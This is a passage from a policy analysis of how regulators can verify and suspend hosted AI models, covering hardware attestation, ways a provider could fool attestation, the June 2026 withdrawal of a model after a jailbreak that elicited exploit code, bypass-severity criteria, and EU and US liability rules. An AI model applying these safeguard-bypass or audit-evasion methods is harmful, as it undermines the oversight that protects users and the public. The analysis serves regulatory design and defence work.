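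For a regulator with access to the model, rechecking is much more efficient than a proof, since it takes about as much computation as running the sampled prompts again. But Song points out that the auditor needs the weights, the seed and the full text of the prompt, including any hidden instructions. A provider of a closed model could let the auditor run the check in a protected environment, as in an attestable audit. To protect customers' privacy, the auditor could send its own prompts through ordinary accounts and recheck only those.

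### Where attestation can fail

Attestation requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Anyone who stole the chip maker's signing keys could forge reports, and a fault in its firmware could let altered software pass as genuine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can decide which to trust. Someone with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat its protections, which is a particular problem when the provider under inspection owns the building that houses it.

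A provider could also attest one server and answer prompts from another. To prevent this, the protected environment can create its own encryption key and include the public half in its signed report. The customer's software encrypts each prompt with that key, so only the attested environment can read it. The environment could still pass the prompt on to a cheaper model elsewhere, so an inspector has to read the serving code and confirm that it never does this.

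Even then, a provider with 100 servers might attest only ten of them and send every regulator to those ten. The best protection is for customers' software to refuse any server without a valid attestation report, but customers can't arrange this by themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt against a provider without its cooperation. Customers who buy through a reseller are in an even weaker position, because the reseller may not pass on the provider's reports. Regulators who want attestation will therefore probably have to require it.

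### What is running today

Companies already use attestation at scale, mainly to protect privacy. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI tasks too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system was extended this year to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and the company publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Apple also requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers for components that could leak users' data. It planned to phase in the full protections on Google's servers over the summer.

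Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest existing model for a rule on AI services, because a server that can't prove it is running approved software gets no requests. But Apple approves its own software, while under a regulation someone else would control the list of approved software.

Other services are harder to assess. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Meta runs a similar system for WhatsApp and that Google has launched Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026) says that outsiders can't easily verify Google's claims, because the company has published neither the source code nor the finished software. It also describes a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a high-level design without a deployable implementation.

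Businesses that buy access to the leading models still can't get this evidence. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026 and found that none of them offered attested answers through their model APIs. Ansari expects attestation to need two or three more years of engineering and zero-knowledge proofs to be five to ten years away. The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs now looks too long, because it was based on demonstrations with small models, and FlashProve appeared less than two months later with a model of about 400 billion parameters. Proving every answer would still take far too much computation, but proving a small random sample would not.

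### A rule that requires a valid report

Suppose a regulator authorises a service on condition that each of its servers presents a valid report when it starts and every hour afterwards. With 2,000 servers, the service would send 48,000 reports a day. If one in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, such as a lost network connection, about five would fail each day. A rule that withdrew authorisation after any failure would close the service on its first day. A failed report should therefore take one server out of use. The whole service should lose its authorisation only if the provider keeps using servers that have failed or cannot restore valid reports by a deadline.

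| Event | What happens to the servers | What happens to the authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| One server fails to report | It receives no requests until it passes | Continues |
| A server reports an unapproved version | It stops at once, and the provider explains within a day | Ends if the provider keeps using the server |
| Most servers cannot produce valid reports | They stop, and the provider has 24 hours to fix them | Ends after 24 hours, until valid reports return |
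| The regulator's checking system is down | They continue on their last valid reports for up to 72 hours | Continues |
| The provider needs an emergency patch | They run the patched version under provisional approval | Continues |

An outage at the regulator is not the provider's fault, so patients and businesses shouldn't lose a working service because of it. The grace period does create a risk that someone will run unapproved software. The protected record of opened files can remove much of this risk, because a server's next report will show everything it has loaded since it started. Restarting the server wipes the record, so a server that restarts during the outage should stay out of use until the checking system returns. A second checking system, run by a different organisation, would make such outages rarer.

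The problem is more serious if researchers find a way to forge reports from a widely used chip. Every server with that chip would become untrustworthy at once, even if nobody had tampered with any of them. The regulator could let the service continue for a limited time while auditors rechecked a larger sample of its answers. It could also require the provider to update the chips' firmware or move to other hardware.

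Regulators need a quick way to add emergency patches to the approved list. Suppose a researcher reports on Monday morning that outsiders can switch off a service's filters. By early afternoon the provider has repaired the serving code and sent the regulator the new hash with a description of the change. Each component has its own hash, so the regulator can confirm within minutes that the weights, adapters and filters have not changed. The regulator approves the patched version for seven days, and the provider restarts its servers in batches. On Wednesday the regulator removes the old version from the list, and any server still running it fails its next check. The provider has until the following Monday to submit full test results. If it misses that deadline, it has no approved version left to run. If it submits them on time, the provisional approval should last until the regulator finishes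 its review.

If the repair requires retraining, the hash of the weights will change, so a quick comparison with the approved hash will not be enough. The provider could first run a short, fixed set of safety tests as an attestable audit, which might take a few hours. Until the new version passes, the provider could block the affected type of request with a filter.

An unchanged hash does not guarantee safe behaviour, so a server can pass every hourly check while attackers exploit a weakness in the approved version. The regulator therefore has to remove a version from the list when it fails a later safety test. It also needs staff on call at all hours, because provisional approval that takes two days is little help during an attack.

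## Why Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 and how it returned

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a hosted model that nobody had altered. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, or a way past its safeguards, within three days of its release. The model returned 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had added a new filter and made several promises to the government.

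### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Neither release needed a licence. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by what they spend, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the order's section on testing said it gave no authority for mandatory licensing. The testing programme was not due until July. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be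 the order's first test case.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, instead attributes the 90-minute limit to the formal directive.

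That directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

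On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic began restoring wider access the next day.

Reuters saw the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the models. According to its report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

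- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models and future ones
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

These promises don't include a test that Fable 5's safeguards must keep passing, so an inspector could not use them to decide whether permission should end again.

### What the two sides disagreed about

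A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls and that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Officials said Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that the National Security Agency had reached a similar conclusion, and that the exposed abilities also included chemistry and biology. If these accounts were right, the failure was serious, because the case for offering Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards.

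Anthropic described a much smaller problem, in which the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

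These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the most the bypass could do, since a researcher may demonstrate a technique on an easy target and stop there. A better experiment would use the bypass on difficult targets and compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5 and an older model. The result would show that the officials were right if Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5, or that Anthropic was right if it did no better than the older model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test like this. The government published no evidence with its order, so outsiders could not settle the question.

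The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix a fault and that the first call contained only a demand to take the model down. This may be compatible with the officials' account, because Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model over an unexplained threat and still been willing to repair it.

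### A repair that changed the system

To repair the model, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of this is unavoidable, because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it may ask for the same thing. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic believed the bypass had let through only requests within that margin, not the dangerous ones.

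A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, the provider can suspend the account, and Anthropic says the little that does get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Even so, a regulator should ask how well a safeguard holds up against repeated attempts.

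Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had suspended the model while the old safeguards were in place. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and a safeguard that is strong in general can still have one serious weakness.

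Fable 5 lost permission to operate in the form Anthropic had released and regained it after being modified. The only technical repair Anthropic describes is to the classifier, so the model's weights probably didn't change. A hash check that covered the classifier would therefore have passed the suspended version and rejected the repaired one.

Anthropic offered the new classifier and its promises together, so it is unclear how much the repair contributed to the government's decision. According to AInauten's summary, officials first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and they evidently accepted weaker ones. The episode shows that a provider can switch off a hosted model within hours and repair it in under three weeks, but not whether the suspension prevented an attack.

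### Four criteria for judging a bypass

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria in June.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far more than existing tools offer, enough to speed up even experts | Low on Anthropic's tests; high if it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
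| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks | Low by Anthropic's account; high by the officials' |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique works on the first or second try, with little skilled effort | Uncertain: the request was simple, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tries it took |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online | Probably moderate: specialists found it, but it needed no exotic trick |

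Anthropic did not specify how to combine the four scores, and the choice matters. Suppose an assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and adds up the scores. By Anthropic's account of the facts, the Fable 5 bypass might get 0, 1, 3 and 2, a total of 6. A secret, laborious technique that unlocked every dangerous ability would get 3, 3, 0 and 0, also a total of 6, though few people would consider the two equally serious.

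Keeping the scores in two pairs would be better. Capability gain and breadth measure how much harm an attacker could do, so they should determine whether suspension is an option. Ease and discoverability measure how soon an attack might come, so they should set the deadline for a repair. Under this rule, Fable 5 would have stayed in service during a routine fix if Anthropic's account was correct, but the officials' account could have justified taking the model down the same day. The criteria therefore cannot settle the June dispute by themselves, but they show what evidence is needed to settle it.

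A developer that scores a bypass of its own model has an interest in a low score, so someone else should check the result. Because the score measures capability gain over other tools, the same bypass will score lower each time a rival releases a stronger model, even if the danger to the public hasn't fallen. Measuring the gain against a fixed baseline would help, as it would with open-weight releases.

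Ball thinks that how severe a bypass is is a technical question that political leaders are badly placed to judge. He writes in Hyperdimensional that they judged it in June with little time, little technical context and existing prejudices about the company. He would have private expert bodies decide such questions under public supervision.

### Notice, evidence and a chance to repair

The government did not publish its order or the legal basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to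 particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

There is a reasonable case for using export law here. The export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Export controls can also be imposed quickly, and a month of hearings would have been far too slow if officials believed that foreign attackers could already use the full abilities of Mythos 5.

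The government could have acted just as quickly and still given Anthropic more detail. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter did not specify the concern. Amazon's researchers had already produced a report, so the government could have sent it, or a secure summary, when it made the 1 p.m. call. Anthropic's engineers could then have tried to reproduce the bypass that afternoon. The government should also have stated in the order what result would end the suspension. Without that, Anthropic could not know whether it had to block one technique, block every technique or repair its relationship with the White House.

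Ball compares this with how the Food and Drug Administration refuses a drug. The law lists the permitted reasons, the agency must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. These duties protect the public as well as the company, because a written reason lets other developers check their own products for the same fault.

Secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. The public record doesn't prove this, but an order with published reasons would have been much easier to defend. Ball criticises Anthropic too, and thinks it was naive to release such a powerful model during that dispute without extreme caution.

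By the end of June, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Jerusalem Post. The delay fits Ball's view that frontier developers now need government approval in practice, whatever the executive order says.

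### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Anthropic had itself called for the government to have legal authority to stop dangerous deployments, with safeguards against its misuse, in its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that wrote these ideas into legislative language.

Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before blocking a model's release or use. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay,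 would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in service. This omission could affect the outcome of a close case, although a judge who has found an imminent catastrophic risk would be unlikely to ignore that harm. Adding one clause would fix the omission.

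Hashim also objects that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Because of the second problem, Calvin thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

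*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the court's role by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

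Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He thinks this already happened with Fable 5, "in a terrible ad hoc fashion," and would prefer a formal procedure that allows a quick court challenge.

| Procedure | Who decides first | What they must show | Does the model run during the dispute? |
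|---|---|---|---|
| The June directive | Commerce Department | No public standard | No |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | No, once the Secretary issues an order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Yes, until the court blocks it |
| Mowshowitz's proposal | The government | Not specified | No, but a court challenge follows quickly |

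Fable 5 would probably have stayed in service under Anthropic's draft. Amazon's examples, as Anthropic describes them, fall far short of a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even strong evidence for the officials' version might not have been enough, because a model's ability to help hackers doesn't mean a disaster is imminent. A power that covers only imminent catastrophes leaves out the more common case, in which a safeguard has clearly failed but nobody can yet predict what attackers will do. A lesser order, such as a repair deadline backed by daily fines, would suit that case better.

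One possible compromise in the dispute over timing is for Congress to let a judge suspend a model for a few days based on written evidence, then require a full hearing with the developer present. The government could act within hours, but someone outside the executive branch would have read the evidence before millions of people lost a service. Mowshowitz points out that workplace safety law similarly lets a court issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

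Neither the draft nor this compromise would prevent a repeat of the June withdrawal unless it also limited export controls. Cimino said Anthropic's proposal "doesn't replace" export controls, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same directive even if the draft had been law. Hashim sees the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it, but the draft would not stop another such directive.

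In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). Evaluators already working inside Anthropic could have tested the bypass on both models the same day and given the company and the government the same results.

### Customers who lose a service overnight

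The directive reached Anthropic early on a Friday evening. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every tool that called it, including any that switched automatically to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to disable or reroute those connections and record which substitute they used. It warned that the substitute might need its own review under the customer's contracts, validation procedures or industry rules.

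Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily, and Opus 4.8 was still available. The same order a year after release would have done far more damage. A hospital that had tested its message-sorting system with only one model, for example, would have had to use an untested replacement or sort every message by hand over a weekend.

A narrower order could have avoided much of the disruption. The directive excluded people by nationality, although the danger came from a type of request. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The directive also excluded foreigners whose work posed no hacking risk, such as an accountant drafting a memo. The government could have told Anthropic to send every request involving code to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have temporarily lost the better model, but everyone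 else could have kept it. This would not have been enough if the bypass also exposed dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, as the National Security Agency reportedly believed.

The directive also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence, even though the reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Some of them waited two weeks to get it back. A regulator could approve such users in advance, so that they would keep their access during an emergency order for the public version.

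If a provider keeps pinned versions available, a customer could choose one as a fallback, test it in advance and decide whether requests should switch to it automatically. For services where an interruption could injure someone, a regulator could require the operator to practise the switch, as hospitals test their backup generators.

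## Who is responsible when a released system degrades

Anthropic built, ran and repaired Fable 5, so the government knew which company to contact. But most AI products involve several companies. If a clinic's system starts to misjudge patients, the fault may lie with the laboratory that trained the model, the vendor that adapted it or the clinic that uses it.

Keeping a system sound, reporting its failures and paying for harm are separate legal duties, and they don't always fall on the same company. A vendor may have to report a failure that only the laboratory can repair. A patient may also be able to claim compensation from a vendor that wasn't careless.

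### How another company becomes the provider

The EU AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, which must manage the system's risks, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. Another company takes over these duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

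Endal and colleagues find rebranding and repurposing fairly easy to recognise, and substantial modification much harder. A company can become a provider without modifying the software. In one of CERRE's examples, a business licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which makes the business the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a business becomes the provider if personnel staff occasionally ask a chatbot to compare candidates, or if an AI agent starts doing so by itself as part of a larger task, without anyone having decided to change its purpose.

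The original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for the changed system, but it must give the new provider the information, technical access and other help needed to comply. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act doesn't settle what form this statement must take or whether technical barriers must support it. If a line in the terms of service is enough, the duty will be easy to escape. The Act also doesn't appear to require the new provider to report the modification to the original provider, which may therefore not know that anyone needs its help.

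A newer rule makes providers responsible for some failures of their safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. According to the legal briefing *Digital omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal is done* (2026), the ban covers results that users can obtain "without significant technical modification." Under the recitals of the amending regulation, providers should also respond when someone reports a way around the safeguards, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. Regulators will have to decide whether the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals counts as a significant modification.

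### Why a model's modifier answers only for the change

Someone who changes a general-purpose model enough to become its provider has narrower duties than the original developer. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that these duties cover only the modification. The modifier might add details of its new data and training methods to the original documentation. This limit is sensible because the modifier never saw most of the original training data and could not describe it accurately.

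Dividing responsibility between the original developer and the modifier works for documents but not for behaviour. Usama and Qadir found that a narrow update can change decisions in unrelated areas, so nobody can test a modification separately from the model it modifies. If the modified model is dangerous, each party can blame the other's work.

Almost all fine-tuning falls below the Commission's one-third threshold, so the modifier does not normally become a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines say who is responsible for the modified model in that case. Implicitly, the original developer is responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the developer may not know about the change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report it.

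Orrick therefore advises developers to use contracts, which can require customers to report modifications, allow audits and reimburse the developer for any fine that results from a customer's breach. Developers of open-weight models have less freedom to impose such terms, because a model loses the Act's exemptions for open-source licences if users cannot freely modify and distribute it. The Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions, but people who download a model anonymously are unlikely to report their modifications.

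### Gaps along the supply chain

The Act requires a company that supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to CERRE's paper on modifications, explains why this will often fail. A vendor may reach a laboratory's model through a cloud company and have no contract with the laboratory. An agent may contact an outside web service while it runs, and the service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

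Schnurr would have the laboratory pass information to the cloud company, and the cloud company pass it to the vendor, under their existing contracts. He would impose the statutory duty only on suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system. This is more practical than asking every vendor to find every supplier, but any company in the chain could delay a warning. A laboratory that sells only through a cloud company would also have no direct duty to the vendor.

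Investigations have a similar gap. The provider of a high-risk system must report and investigate a serious incident, but the Act gives suppliers no duty to help beyond what their written agreement with the provider covers. The provider must also keep the system logs it controls, but it usually cannot see logs on a supplier's servers. The provider may therefore know what it sent to a supplier's model and what came back, but not which version of the model produced the output.

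Schnurr suggests that suppliers send warnings about updates and newly found risks without waiting for a request. This is essential for silent updates, because a vendor cannot ask about a change it doesn't know about.

His paper appeared in June 2026, just before the EU amended the Act. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and punish breaches. The briefing on the final deal describes it as imposing "structured contractual and operational cooperation," which still leaves companies to work out much of the detail in their contracts.

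Supervision is also split between EU and national authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group made both the system and its general-purpose model. If a vendor builds on another company's model, national authorities will usually supervise the system while the AI Office supervises the model. An investigator may need records from both to explain one failure.

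### Security updates during a support period

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, goes further than the AI Act on patches. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for free, throughout a stated support period. The period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

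For AI systems, this duty has large gaps. It covers a downloaded app and any of the maker's servers that the app needs to work, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. It excludes medical devices, which have their own safety rules, and open-source software supplied outside a business. It is unclear whether a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's refusals counts as a vulnerability under the Act. A company could therefore patch its login system promptly, leave its model's safeguards broken and argue that it had complied.

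### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still covers older products. A chatbot launched in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules until its provider substantially modifies it, which legally makes it a new product.

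The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), as adopted, treats software as a product however customers obtain it. Its recitals include software that people use over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer is therefore liable for harm from a faulty update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that stops supplying them may have to pay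 for any harm that results.

Under the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model is responsible only for the change. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. They are responsible for the whole product unless they prove that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. A company that rebuilds a car's engine could probably prove that the airbags were unaffected, but a company that fine-tunes a neural network will find this much harder, because the training can alter behaviour anywhere in the model.

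An injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

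The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a badly retrained system will need another legal basis for a claim.

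The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove under national law, but withdrew it last year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. This reply doesn't address the need for liability rules, because regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't give the company's victims a right to compensation.

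National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and at least one, Austria's, will probably be late. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but its government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts would have to apply existing national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive where possible.

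### Altered products in the United States

American product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product, but their decisions about altered machines are a useful guide. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured after reaching through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that had been safe until the customer substantially altered it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of such a change.

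A laboratory could use the *Robinson* argument if a customer trained away its model's refusals and someone was hurt. The argument would be weaker if the laboratory sold the fine-tuning service without warning customers that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. It would not help if the laboratory's own update to the model had caused the harm.

Failing to update is harder to challenge. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, supports a duty to warn about dangers found after a sale if a reasonable seller would give a warning. But it makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered the recall, or if the seller has started one and handled it carelessly. These rules are written for products the seller no longer controls, so someone injured by a hosted model could argue that its provider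 was still running the model and was negligent to leave a known fault in place.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat a business as the developer of an AI product it deploys if the business substantially modifies the product. The EU rule is similar.

Contracts shift much of the risk between companies. Suppose a vendor pays a laboratory $200,000 a year under a contract that limits the laboratory's liability to one year's fees. If a faulty update harms a patient and the vendor has to pay $3 million in compensation, it can recover at most $200,000 under the contract. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses. The patient, who never signed the contract, can still sue the laboratory, but a customer who has lost only money often has no claim beyond what the contract allows. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan's clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

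In the EU, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, but companies can agree on how to divide the cost afterwards. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software component to promise not to seek to recover compensation from that supplier.

### One chain and three failures

Suppose a laboratory sells access to a hosted model. A vendor fine-tunes it through the laboratory's service and sells the result under its own name, as a system that ranks patients' messages by urgency. The system goes on sale in late 2028, after the EU rules for high-risk medical systems take effect. At a clinic that uses it, the system ranks a message describing stroke symptoms as routine, and the patient suffers lasting damage.

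| Cause of the error | Who may owe the patient compensation in the EU | Likely defendants in the United States | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's tuning | The vendor, and possibly the laboratory | The vendor, and the laboratory if it failed to warn | Whether the untuned model would have made the same error |
| The laboratory's unannounced update | The vendor and the laboratory | The laboratory and the vendor | Which version answered |
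| The clinic's refusal of a patch | The clinic, and the vendor if the flaw was there at release | The clinic, and possibly the vendor | When the flaw arose, and whether the patch would have prevented the error |

If the vendor's tuning caused the error, the patient can claim from the vendor without working out which company's training was at fault. The manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for the components it chose. The laboratory could argue that the defect came from the vendor's design, which is a defence for component makers. But the laboratory authorised the tuning and ran it on its own servers, so a court might decide that it controlled the modification.

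To recover money from the laboratory, the vendor would need to show that the original model was already faulty. It could test this by giving the patient's message to the original and the tuned version 100 times each. If the tuned version ranked the message as routine 40 times and the original did so twice, the tuning would be the likely cause. Nobody could run this comparison if the laboratory had already retired the original.

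If the laboratory's unannounced update caused the error, the vendor is still liable to the patient. The vendor's contract probably allowed the laboratory to update the model, and the directive treats updates that a manufacturer has consented to as within the manufacturer's control. The patient can claim the full amount from either company. But showing that the old model would have ranked the message correctly isn't enough to prove that the updated one was defective, because the existence of a better version doesn't by itself make another one defective.

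The vendor may not be able to prove that an update happened. The patient can also sue the laboratory and ask the court to order it to disclose its records. If the laboratory refuses, the court must presume a defect. If the laboratory never kept the records, the patient has a weaker case, because the AI Act's logging duty applies to the vendor's high-risk system and not to the laboratory's model. Contracts should therefore require the laboratory to attach a version number to every answer and log its updates.

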